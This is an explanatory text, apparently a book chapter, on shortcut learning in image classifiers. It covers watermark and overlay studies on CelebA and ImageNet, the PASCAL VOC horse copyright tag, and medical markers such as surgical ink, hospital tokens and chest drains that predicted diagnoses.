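Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared all four methods and P-ClArC under conditions they expected to be hard. One of their five datasets is very close to our example. It consists of CelebA photographs, 128 pixels wide and high, labeled "smiling" or "not smiling", each with a watermark in the lower right corner. The watermark ranges from transparent to opaque, and its opacity correlates with the label. For the group counts, a watermark is faint if its opacity is below 0.5 and bold otherwise.

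They made two versions with 800 training images each.

| | Symmetric, faint | Symmetric, bold | Asymmetric, faint | Asymmetric, bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not smiling | 392 | 8 | 200 | 200 |
| Smiling | 8 | 392 | 392 | 8 |

In the symmetric version, a bold watermark nearly always meant a smile, and the training mix rate was 2%. In the asymmetric version, a bold watermark nearly always meant no smile, but a faint one was a much weaker clue. For each version, the researchers chose settings using 200 validation images with the same proportions. The test set was balanced, with 4,850 images in each of the four groups.

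The network was a randomly initialized ResNet-18. After standard training on the symmetric version, it scored 94.0% on the validation images and 51.3% on the balanced test, with 7.3% in the worst group. The reported averages imply that, despite its high validation accuracy, it got all four conflict images in the validation set wrong.

This network hadn't memorised the exceptions either. Its training accuracy was 89.8%, and the group figures work out to 3 correct answers on the 16 conflict images. Just Train Twice, a popular method for training without overlay labels, trains a first network, assumes that the images it gets wrong are mostly from rare groups, and gives them extra weight in a second round of training. That assumption would fail here, because the network got 82 training images wrong and only 13 of them were conflict images. Delzer and Bender did not include Just Train Twice in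 their comparison, and its first network would normally have its own settings, but ordinary mistakes can easily outnumber the useful ones, as they did here.

They then applied each method to the trained networks, using correct overlay labels where a method needed them.

| Method | Symmetric, average | Symmetric, worst group | Asymmetric, average | Asymmetric, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 51.3% | 7.3% | 59.4% | 1.0% |
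| DFR | 57.5% | 34.1% | 58.2% | 1.5% |
| Group DRO | 56.3% | 4.8% | 64.0% | 42.7% |
| P-ClArC | 65.9% | 27.6% | 65.6% | 14.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 68.7% | 32.6% | 80.5% | 65.4% |
| CFKD | 79.6% | 51.2% | 86.6% | 84.4% |

The averages give equal weight to all four groups. CFKD did best on both versions, but in the symmetric version it classified only about half of the images in its worst group correctly, which is no better than chance. Group DRO, which is designed to improve accuracy on the worst group, lowered it slightly in the symmetric version and raised it substantially in the asymmetric one.

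CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions of the five datasets and the second highest on two. The exception was the asymmetric version of a set of tissue images from two hospitals, where the colour cast differed between hospitals and correlated with the diagnosis. CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged there at 75.4%, while DFR did best with 81.8%. The researchers looked at the altered tissue images but couldn't work out what had gone wrong, partly because judging such images takes an expert.

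### Was the comparison fair?

Bender is the first author of the paper that introduced CFKD, so this is not an independent test of it. A larger concern is that Delzer and Bender used a second network, rather than a person, as the teacher that judged the altered pictures. They trained this network on a version of the data in which all groups were equally large, so CFKD received information from balanced data that the other methods did not have. They defend this by assuming that a practitioner could classify such pictures accurately, which is reasonable for smiles. But CFKD generated four altered pictures for each of the 1,000 training and validation images, so a person would have had to judge about 4,000 pictures. A developer with that much help might prefer to use it to find and label real conflict images, if any are available, and the study has no baseline of that kind.

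DFR and Group DRO worked under handicaps. The developers of DFR recommend retraining the last layer on images that the network has not seen, and in their own experiment this set was a quarter of the size of the training data. Delzer and Bender wanted every method to have the same data, so they used 32 of the original training images, 8 from each group. If the network already gets those right, the loss is close to zero and the last layer hardly changes. The smile results fit this explanation. In the asymmetric version, the network had fitted every training image, and DFR achieved nothing. In the symmetric version, it had not, and DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 34.1%. (Delzer and Bender name a dataset of ovarian follicles as the only one the network had not nearly fitted, but their own table of training accuracies shows that the symmetric smile data are another.)

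Group DRO is normally used instead of standard training. Here it was used after standard training to correct the network, when the loss was often already very small.

Each version of a dataset also had only one trained network, so the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. Earlier sections gave reasons to expect large differences between networks that differ only in random seed. A gap of 20 points, like the one between CFKD and DFR on symmetric smiles, is probably real, but a gap of one or two points is weak evidence that one method is better.

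### Choosing settings with four conflict images

All these methods require choosing settings. RR-ClArC needs a layer, a way of computing *v* and a value of λ. Delzer and Bender tried many combinations, with λ between 0.1 and 10 million, and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. But the symmetric validation set has only two images in each conflict group.

A group of two images can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, so one conflict image changes the average over the four groups by 12.5 points. An agreeing image changes it by only about a quarter of a point. A model that is right on 80% of conflict images has a 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% chance of getting all four in the validation set right, and a model that is right on 50% has a 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% chance. If a researcher tries 40 settings as poor as the second model, and their mistakes are independent, two or three will get perfect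 scores on average. The more settings the researcher tries, the more likely it is that the winner was lucky.

In the asymmetric version of the hair-colour task, Delzer and Bender tried P-ClArC at different depths in the network. It scored highest on the test set at layer 6 but highest on the validation set at layer 1, so they selected a worse model. They also missed a better model in the ovarian follicle task, although the smallest group there should have had about a dozen validation images. The P-ClArC model they selected scored 76.6% on the test set, while computing *v* another way with the same settings would have given 81.1%. A dozen validation images per group may therefore still be too few.

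Group DRO and DFR have fewer settings to search, so a good result is less likely to come from a lucky choice of settings. CFKD replaces the validation groups with the share of altered pictures whose label has changed according to the teacher. This share rises as the network's criteria for a smile get closer to the teacher's. It needs no overlay labels, but it is only as reliable as the teacher and the generated pictures.

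Wrong overlay labels make model selection even less reliable. Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy, a tool that groups images by the pixels a network relied on. For the symmetric smile data, SpRAy assigned 42 of the 1,000 training and validation images to the two conflict groups, but only 13 of those belonged there. With these labels, RR-ClArC's average test accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0%, while Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 4.8% to 40.8%. Group DRO's improvement with worse labels is hard to explain except by chance in the selection. RR-ClArC's fall had the same cause. One of its models did about as well on the test as the best model trained with correct labels, but it ranked twelfth on the validation set.

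## Watermarks and tags already present in photograph datasets

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew about the overlay because they had added it themselves. When an overlay is already in the photographs, somebody has to notice it before anyone can test for it, which took years for one well-known dataset.

### A copyright tag on horse photographs

PASCAL VOC was an object recognition competition, and its 2007 dataset of 9,963 photographs became a standard benchmark. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the organisers had collected the pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In both the training and test sets, about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small copyright tag near the bottom edge.

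Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, found the tag while comparing two kinds of classifier. One was a deep network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises a picture's small-scale patterns as a long list of numbers, which a linear classifier then uses. The researchers measured average precision, which is high if a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one. The network scored 81.60% on horses and the Fisher classifier 80.45%. On sheep they scored 74.04% and 49.58%, so judging by the scores alone, sheep would have seemed the more worrying category.

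To see what the classifiers relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a classifier's output score among the pixels. It works backwards from the output. If unit *j* has relevance *R*ⱼ, and input *i* contributed *z*ᵢⱼ to that unit, the input receives

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

A unit with relevance 2 whose two inputs contributed 3 and 1 passes back 1.5 to the first and 0.5 to the second. In this basic version, the relevances of all the pixels add up to the output score. Most of the relevance fell on the horse for the deep network, while almost all of it fell on the corner with the tag for the Fisher classifier.

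In Kim and colleagues' trial, people often misread maps of this kind, so the edited pictures are better evidence. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher classifier correctly found no horse in this picture, but it found one when they added the tag. The meadow was in both versions, so it can't explain the change.

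These are edits to individual pictures, so they don't give an overlay-following rate. The tag also can't have been the classifier's only cue, because four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, and a classifier that used only the tag would have scored far below 80%.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one of the classifiers relied on the tag. The Fisher classifier describes eight areas of the picture separately (the whole, three strips and four quarters), so it can easily use a mark that is always in the same place. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses, so it could reuse that learning.

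### Finding the tag with SpRAy

Looking through relevance maps one by one is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), the tool that Delzer and Bender later used to produce overlay labels. It computes a relevance map for every picture in a class, shrinks each map to a small grid, such as 20 × 20, and links it to the maps most similar to it. Let *W* be a matrix with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and let *D* be a diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. SpRAy computes the eigenvalues of

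*L* = *D* − *W*

or of a normalised version of it. The number of zero eigenvalues is the number of groups with no links between them. Four maps linked in two separate pairs, for example, give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Groups in real data usually have a few links between them, so the user looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

The Fisher classifier's relevance maps for horses formed four groups. One group highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. When the researchers ran the same analysis on the pictures themselves, or on the deep network's maps, they found only one main group. The tag groups therefore came from how the Fisher classifier worked, and sorting the pictures by appearance would not have revealed them. A person still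 has to look at each group and judge whether the cue is legitimate.

SpRAy also revealed that the deep network had learned to use the filled-in margins of aeroplane pictures. The network only accepts square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty margins by repeating the border pixels, which usually gave smooth blue bands for aeroplanes. Changing how the margins were filled strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this reliance on the margins when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand.

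### Chinese watermarks on cartons

Li, Evtimov and colleagues found a similar problem in ImageNet (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2022). Many training pictures in the class "carton" have a Chinese watermark across the middle with the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. The carton pictures in the validation set, which researchers normally use for testing, have no such watermark, so the usual test happens to remove the overlay for this class. ResNet-50 gets 76% of all validation pictures right but only 48% of the cartons.

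Cartons might simply be hard to recognise, so Li and colleagues added a watermark to the test pictures. Their test set, ImageNet-W, is the ImageNet validation set with the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times across each picture in half-transparent white. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the six characters are about 36 pixels high and run almost from edge to edge. If the watermark is a cue for "carton", the carton pictures are agreeing images and the pictures in the other 999 classes are conflict images.

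ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across the models in their main comparison, Li and colleagues report that overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points, while accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7 points. The table gives some of the results, and its last column shows the change in the probability of "carton", averaged over all the pictures.

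| Model | Training pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Change with watermark | Change on cartons | Change in carton probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| RegNet | ImageNet | 80.8% | −14.1 | +32 | +3.74 |
| SEER (a RegNet) | a billion from Instagram, then ImageNet | 83.3% | −6.5 | +18 | +0.56 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
| CLIP (ViT-L) | OpenAI's captioned pictures | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
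| CLIP (ViT-H) | LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 | +0.03 |
| MAE (ViT-H) | ImageNet | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 | +0.43 |

ViT stands for vision transformer, a more recent design than the convolutional ResNet and RegNet. LAION-2B is a public collection of about two billion captioned pictures from the web.

Much of CLIP's large apparent advantage in robustness over ResNet-50 may have little to do with its training images. A vision transformer of similar size, trained only on ImageNet, lost 6.2 points, compared with CLIP's 4.4. The two differ more on cartons, where the ImageNet-trained model rose 34 points and CLIP rose 12. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, had one of the smallest overall falls but rose 30 points on cartons, so a small fall does not prove that a model hasn't learned the watermark.

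Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, which could explain why CLIP gained on cartons at all. However, the evidence for CLIP is thin because the validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so a rise of 12 points is six pictures. On a second test set with only ten cartons, two ViT-L versions of CLIP gained nothing, while ResNet-50 gained seven pictures. All the models in the table date from 2022 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for newer ones.

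Some figures also differ within Li and colleagues' paper, which gives the fall for a ResNet-50 trained with Mixup as 18.6 points in one table and 12.3 in another. Both are smaller than the fall after standard training, although Mixup led Chidambaram and Ge's linear classifiers to favour constant overlays. The linear-classifier results may not apply to the carton watermarks, because those vary in wording and appearance.

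### What the fall in accuracy measures

The watermark probably did not make ResNet-50 label a quarter of all pictures "carton". It raised the average probability of "carton" from 0.07% to 7.63%. If new "carton" answers accounted for the whole 26.7-point loss in accuracy, the network would have given "carton" an average probability of at most 7.63/26.7 ≈ 29% on those pictures. This is possible with 1,000 classes sharing the probability, but it is low for an answer that replaces a correct one. If "carton" typically had a probability of 70% when it was the top answer, it could account for no more than about 11 of the 26.7 points.

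The same calculation practically rules out cartons as the explanation for the 4.4-point drop in OpenAI's CLIP. The model's average carton probability rose only from about 0.06% to 0.07%.

Some of the loss may come from the pixels that the overlay covers. A control with a neutral overlay would measure this. Li and colleagues ran a close equivalent by writing other texts on the same pictures and testing the same ResNet-50.

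| Text on every picture | Change in accuracy | Change on cartons |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.64 | +40 |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | −6.12 | +22 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.30 | +34 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.66 | +18 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.79 | +4 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.39 | +8 |
| The letters a to l | −5.54 | +4 |

If English text is a fair control, covering the picture accounts for about 6 points, and whatever the network learned about Chinese watermarks accounts for the other 20 or so. The control is imperfect, though, because the characters for "shortcut" have more strokes than Latin letters and so hide more of the picture. A better control would be the same characters broken up into meaningless strokes of equal density.

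Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters, not its content. They are probably right that the meaning is irrelevant, since the carton watermarks don't contain the word "shortcut". But the shape of the characters clearly matters. The Chinese numbers, which have simple shapes, lowered the network's accuracy by 20 points less than the original text did. Even so, accuracy on cartons rose by 22 points. This rise is hard to attribute to the watermark covering part of the image, which should make cartons harder to recognise. The change on cartons is therefore a cleaner measure of the learned cue than the overall fall in accuracy.

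### Monitors, brooms, aprons and safes

The watermark might also push classifiers towards wrong labels other than "carton". In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) looked for such labels in 20 networks trained on ImageNet. They made four copies of each of 998 ImageNet pictures. Three copies carried seven random characters, in Chinese, Latin and Hindi script respectively, and the fourth carried seven random digits. The type size was the same in all four, and the position was random.

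For each class, they asked how well its output score alone separates the marked pictures from the unmarked ones. They measured this with the same kind of AUC as Palepu and Beam, so 0.5 means that the watermark makes no systematic difference. A value near 0 is just as informative as one near 1, because the watermark then reliably lowers the score. The researchers therefore defined the sensitivity of a class as

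*d* = max(AUC, 1 − AUC)

The classes that responded most to Latin letters, Hindi or digits were those where text belongs, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese characters gave higher values, and the classes that responded included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no obvious link to writing. In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to Chinese watermarks. A Chinese watermark lowered the scores of some classes, which can change the prediction even if no other score rises.

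Bykov and colleagues suggest that these sensitive classes could explain the drops in accuracy on ImageNet-W. But their measure, like Yang and colleagues' spurious score, doesn't show how often the predicted label changes. To measure each class's contribution, one would have to take the pictures that a network labels correctly without the watermark but incorrectly with it, and count how often it gives each wrong label.

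The sensitivity can also carry over to new tasks. Developers often keep a network trained on ImageNet fixed and train only a new last layer on their own pictures. Bykov and colleagues did this with the network DenseNet-161 on Caltech-256, a dataset with 256 kinds of object, and some of the new classes responded strongly to Chinese watermarks. They ranked the network's internal features by their sensitivity to the watermarks and retrained the last layer without the most sensitive ones. Leaving out 0.5% of the features reduced the dependence on watermarks considerably, and leaving out up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. This is simpler than most of the methods in the previous section, but it only works for an overlay that the developer already suspects and can add to test pictures.

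### Reducing one cue can strengthen another

ImageNet pictures contain other spurious cues besides watermarks, such as backgrounds. To study two cues under controlled conditions, Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset. Each picture shows a car in the centre, and the task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as pickup trucks. The background is either a town or a country scene. A second object, to the right of the car, is either something from a street, such as a fire hydrant, or a farm animal.

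In the training set, the background matches the car in 95% of the pictures. The object also matches the car in 95%, independently of the background. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 of the 8,000. The test set has equal numbers of every combination. To calculate ordinary accuracy, the researchers weighted the accuracy on each test group by that group's share of the training data. They then measured how far accuracy drops when the background, the object, or both point to the wrong label.

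| Method | Cue labels in training | Ordinary accuracy | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Just Train Twice, one epoch | none | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
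| Just Train Twice, two epochs | none | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | none | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

The figures are averages over six training runs. With standard training, accuracy falls to 28.4% when both cues are wrong, a much larger drop than the other two combined. A test that reversed just the background would have missed most of this drop.

When Group DRO was given labels only for the background, the network relied less on the background but more than twice as much on the object. When it was given labels only for the object, the reverse happened. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

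The linear model from the theory section behaves in the same way. Suppose its inputs are the content and two overlays, all of strength 1 and completely correlated with the label. The maximum-margin weights are then (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A picture with one reversed overlay scores *y*/3, which is correct, because the content and the other overlay together outweigh the reversed one. A picture with both reversed scores −*y*/3, which is wrong. If the weight of the first overlay is forced to zero, the other two weights grow to 1/2 each. A picture with only the second overlay reversed, which the model previously classified correctly, then scores zero and falls on the decision boundary. The comparison with UrbanCars is only rough, because its training data contains exceptions to the correlations.

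Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to the pictures that a first network gets wrong, also reduced reliance on one cue while increasing reliance on the other. Which cue it corrected for depended on how long the first network had trained. After one epoch (one pass through the training data) of standard training, the first network's answers match the background in 82.6% of the validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. Its mistakes are therefore mostly pictures with the wrong background, and giving them extra weight corrects for the background. After the second epoch, both figures are about 71%. The mistakes then include more pictures with the wrong object, so the second round of training corrects for the object instead.

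Li and colleagues report the same pattern on ImageNet, but their evidence is weaker. One of their methods trains a network on pictures with altered textures, which makes it rely less on texture but leaves the shape of a watermark intact. When they retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 this way, the rise on cartons went from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three pictures. Several of the other increases they count are just as small. Training the whole network this way gave a rise of 52 points, compared with 40 for standard training, but that network was also much less accurate on ordinary pictures (60.1%).

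### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues' own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, starts with a list of known cues and a way of altering each one. For UrbanCars, they cut out the cars and objects and pasted them into new combinations, so that either the background or the object no longer matched the car. One shared network feeds three last layers. The first trains on the original pictures, the second on pictures with swapped backgrounds and the third on pictures with swapped objects. An additional classifier learns to tell which kind of picture it has been given. If *P*(*d*) is the probability it assigns to kind *d*, and *s*_*d* is the score from the corresponding last layer, the final score is

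*s* = Σ_*d* *P*(*d*) *s*_*d*

A single layer trained on all the altered pictures has to use one set of weights for all of them. Separate layers can have different weights, and the additional classifier determines how much each layer counts. During training, the researchers stopped this classifier from changing the shared network, because otherwise the network would learn to detect the spurious cues better.

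On UrbanCars, the method did much better than Group DRO trained with labels for both cues, and it lost little ordinary accuracy. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the method used exact outlines of every car and object and Group DRO did not.

For ImageNet, Li and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 four last layers, one each for original pictures and pictures with altered textures, backgrounds or watermarks, and retrained only those layers. The drop in accuracy on ImageNet-W shrank from 25.40 to 6.18 points, and the rise in accuracy on cartons shrank from 30 to 10 points. Ordinary accuracy was almost unchanged at 76.25%. Without the classifier that weights the four layers, accuracy on ImageNet-W still dropped by 17.77 points.

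Most of the improvement on ImageNet-W came from training with watermarks. A single last layer trained on original and watermarked pictures lost 5.78 points, slightly less than the full method, but it did not help with backgrounds or textures. Both methods trained on watermarks made of random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, which prepared the network for the kind of overlay in the test. The researchers acknowledge that their method may strengthen a cue that is not on the list. The remaining fall of about 6 points is close to the fall English text caused in the untreated network, so it may come from the text covering the picture.

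Li and colleagues object to deleting the watermarked pictures before training because someone would first have to find them, and an automatic detector might work for English watermarks but miss Chinese ones. Many of the pictures come from Chinese shopping sites, so deleting them could also leave a network with fewer examples of what objects look like in China. A person could probably check the carton photographs by hand, but checking every class that Bykov and colleagues found to be sensitive would take far longer. They found those classes by testing trained networks, not by looking through the photographs.

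## Markers, ink and tokens in medical images

A radiographer places a metal letter next to the patient to record which side is left or right, and a surgeon may outline a mole in ink before removing it. These marks appear in the image but are not part of the disease. They can predict the diagnosis, however, if doctors ink only the moles that worry them, for example, or if a hospital with sicker patients has its own style of letter.

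Palepu and Beam could change their watermarks because they had added them to the X-rays themselves. Clinical researchers can sometimes vary a real mark too, by photographing the same mole with and without ink. If the network's output changes, the ink is the likely cause. More often, researchers compare hospitals or groups of patients, which differ in many other ways, so they can't tell how much of any loss in performance the mark caused.

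### Surgical ink and false melanoma alarms

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, each without ink and with markings in gentian violet, a purple surgical ink. They also cropped the pictures to show the lesion without the ink.

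| Pictures | Melanomas detected (sensitivity) | Benign moles cleared (specificity) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink raised false alarms from 17 to 58 of the 107 benign moles. The network also detected the one melanoma it had missed before, but anything that raises all the scores will catch more melanomas, even if the network is no better at distinguishing them from benign moles.

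The AUC, which measures ranking, fell by only 0.047. Ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, so most melanomas still ranked above most moles, even though many more moles now exceeded the cut-off for an alarm. Every lesion in that calculation had ink beside it. In a clinic where only some lesions are marked, a mole with ink could outrank a melanoma without it, and the AUC could be much lower.

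Specificity was 13 points higher on the cropped pictures than on the ones that never had ink, so cropping must also help in some way other than removing the ink, perhaps by making the lesion fill more of the picture. The 38-point fall between the first two rows is therefore a better measure of the ink's effect than the 51-point difference between the last two.

The study didn't test a neutral overlay, such as a plaster of the same size, as a control, so we can't tell whether the network responds to surgical ink in particular or to any unusual object near a mole. The researchers suggest that ink may have been more common beside melanomas in the training pictures, which would explain why the network mistook marked benign moles for melanomas.

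Ink could matter even in a dataset with no benign lesions. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that separates melanomas that have grown into the deeper skin from those that have not. The researchers kept pictures with surgical markings because the earlier false alarms had involved benign moles, and their own data contained none. They also acknowledged a theoretical risk that doctors outline the thicker, more suspicious-looking melanomas. If so, ink would predict the label here too. A simple first check would be to count how often ink appears in each class.

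### Colour charts beside benign lesions

Some pictures in ISIC, a public collection of skin images, include coloured patches that serve as colour calibration charts. The patches appear only beside benign lesions, but many benign lesions have no patch, so a lesion without one may be benign or malignant.

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, trained VGG16, a standard image network, to diagnose skin cancer. They then inserted patches beside malignant lesions to create conflict images of a kind missing from the training data. Rieger and colleagues had worked with the same patches in 2020, when they developed a method that penalizes a model during training for relying on irrelevant parts of an image.

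A network that relies on the patch would make a more dangerous mistake than one that relies on ink, because it would classify a cancer as benign. As with Palepu and Beam's watermarks, removing the patches might not reveal the problem, because the network was also trained on many benign lesions without patches.

The journal's editorial, *Special Issue on “Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis”*, summarises the finding that the charts made predictions unreliable. It adds that inserting charts into all the images largely removed the dependence on them. This helps because a chart that appears in every image carries no information about the diagnosis.

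### Letters on COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, many research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took the positive X-rays from one source and the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated such a dataset. The positives came from a collection of 408 X-rays from 262 patients, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negatives came from 112,120 X-rays taken at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Any consistent difference between the sources was therefore completely correlated with the label, including the style of the letters that mark left and right.

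To test the letters, the researchers swapped them between one positive and one negative X-ray. They measured the change in log odds, which for a predicted probability *p* is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Swapping the letters lowered the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive X-ray and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one. A rise of 13.85 is enough to take a probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. Both X-rays had letters before and after the swap, so the presence of lettering alone can't explain the change.

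For comparison, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by their *p*-values, none lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as the letters did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's score more. This is good evidence that the letters mattered for these two X-rays, but one pair is too few to estimate an overlay-following rate.

Shoulder position was another cue besides the letters. Shoulders tended to be higher in the positive X-rays, and moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to its top corners raised the log odds by 6.57.

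### What changes at an outside hospital

DeGrave and colleagues also tested the networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, drawn from collections of 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images. The networks lost about half of their predictive performance. That loss can't all be attributed to the letters, because the patients' position, the edges of the pictures and the image processing had also changed.

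Such differences can be subtle. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one specific cue, and found that sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists. It did not find these cues in three collections curated by medical professionals.

DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the loss. The positive labels in the Spanish data came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had no visible signs of disease. But the loss remained when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Using simpler networks did not reduce the loss either, which fits what Sagawa and colleagues found under standard training.

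A test on outside data can also miss a cue if the cue is present there too. In the Spanish data as well, patient position differed between positive and negative X-rays, so a network could keep using it. The half of the performance that survived therefore can't all be taken as evidence that the network was reading the lungs.

In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative X-rays. A model could then not determine the label just by identifying the hospital, even from cues that nobody has noticed. Hospital and label can still be strongly correlated, though, if the disease is much more common at one hospital than at another.

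### Pneumonia and the hospital token

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a case of this kind in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays, of which 112,120 came from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

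With such a difference, a rule that ignores the lungs can do well. Suppose it gives every X-ray from Mount Sinai one score and every X-ray from the NIH a lower one. If *a* is the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, and *b* is the same share for X-rays without pneumonia, the rule's AUC is

½(1 + *a* − *b*)

In the combined test set, *a* was about 92% and *b* about 20%, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

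They then trained a real network on X-rays from both hospitals. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Recognizing the hospital doesn't help when all the X-rays come from the same one, so the separate scores better measure how well the network reads the lungs.

The network trained on pooled data scored 0.815 in Indiana, down from 0.931. Pooling does not seem to have caused the drop, since networks trained on a single hospital scored lower there (0.725 for the NIH and 0.756 for Mount Sinai). Much of the drop occurred because the 0.931 was inflated.

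In a more controlled experiment, the researchers drew 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied how common pneumonia was at each, while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
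| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about equally well on both tests. The larger the difference between the hospitals, the better it did on new X-rays from them and the worse it tended to do in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by about 0.09 either way. Still, the pattern is consistent with the network having learned to recognise the hospital.

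Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But the token was hardly necessary, because when the researchers divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

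The study by Zech and colleagues has become an example of reliance on markers. Delzer and Bender describe a pneumonia network that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers and not on the disease in the lungs. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that the network used something that differed between the hospitals, and the token was one of many candidates. Zech and colleagues never moved, covered or swapped a token to see whether the pneumonia prediction changed. Because many other regions also identified the hospital, covering the token might have made little difference.

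### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. The drain is an object in the picture, not an overlay, but it works as the same kind of cue. It predicts the label "pneumothorax" even though the label refers to the trapped air, not the treatment.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network that Zech had trained on the NIH X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. A radiologist sorted the test cases by whether they had a drain, and the AUC was 0.94 for those with drains and 0.77 for those without. The network's pneumothorax predictions were correct 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% of the time in the group without.

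About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on those cases. Doctors most need to find the patients without drains, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. Zech and colleagues gave a similar warning about emergency departments, where patients arrive before anyone has put a drain in.

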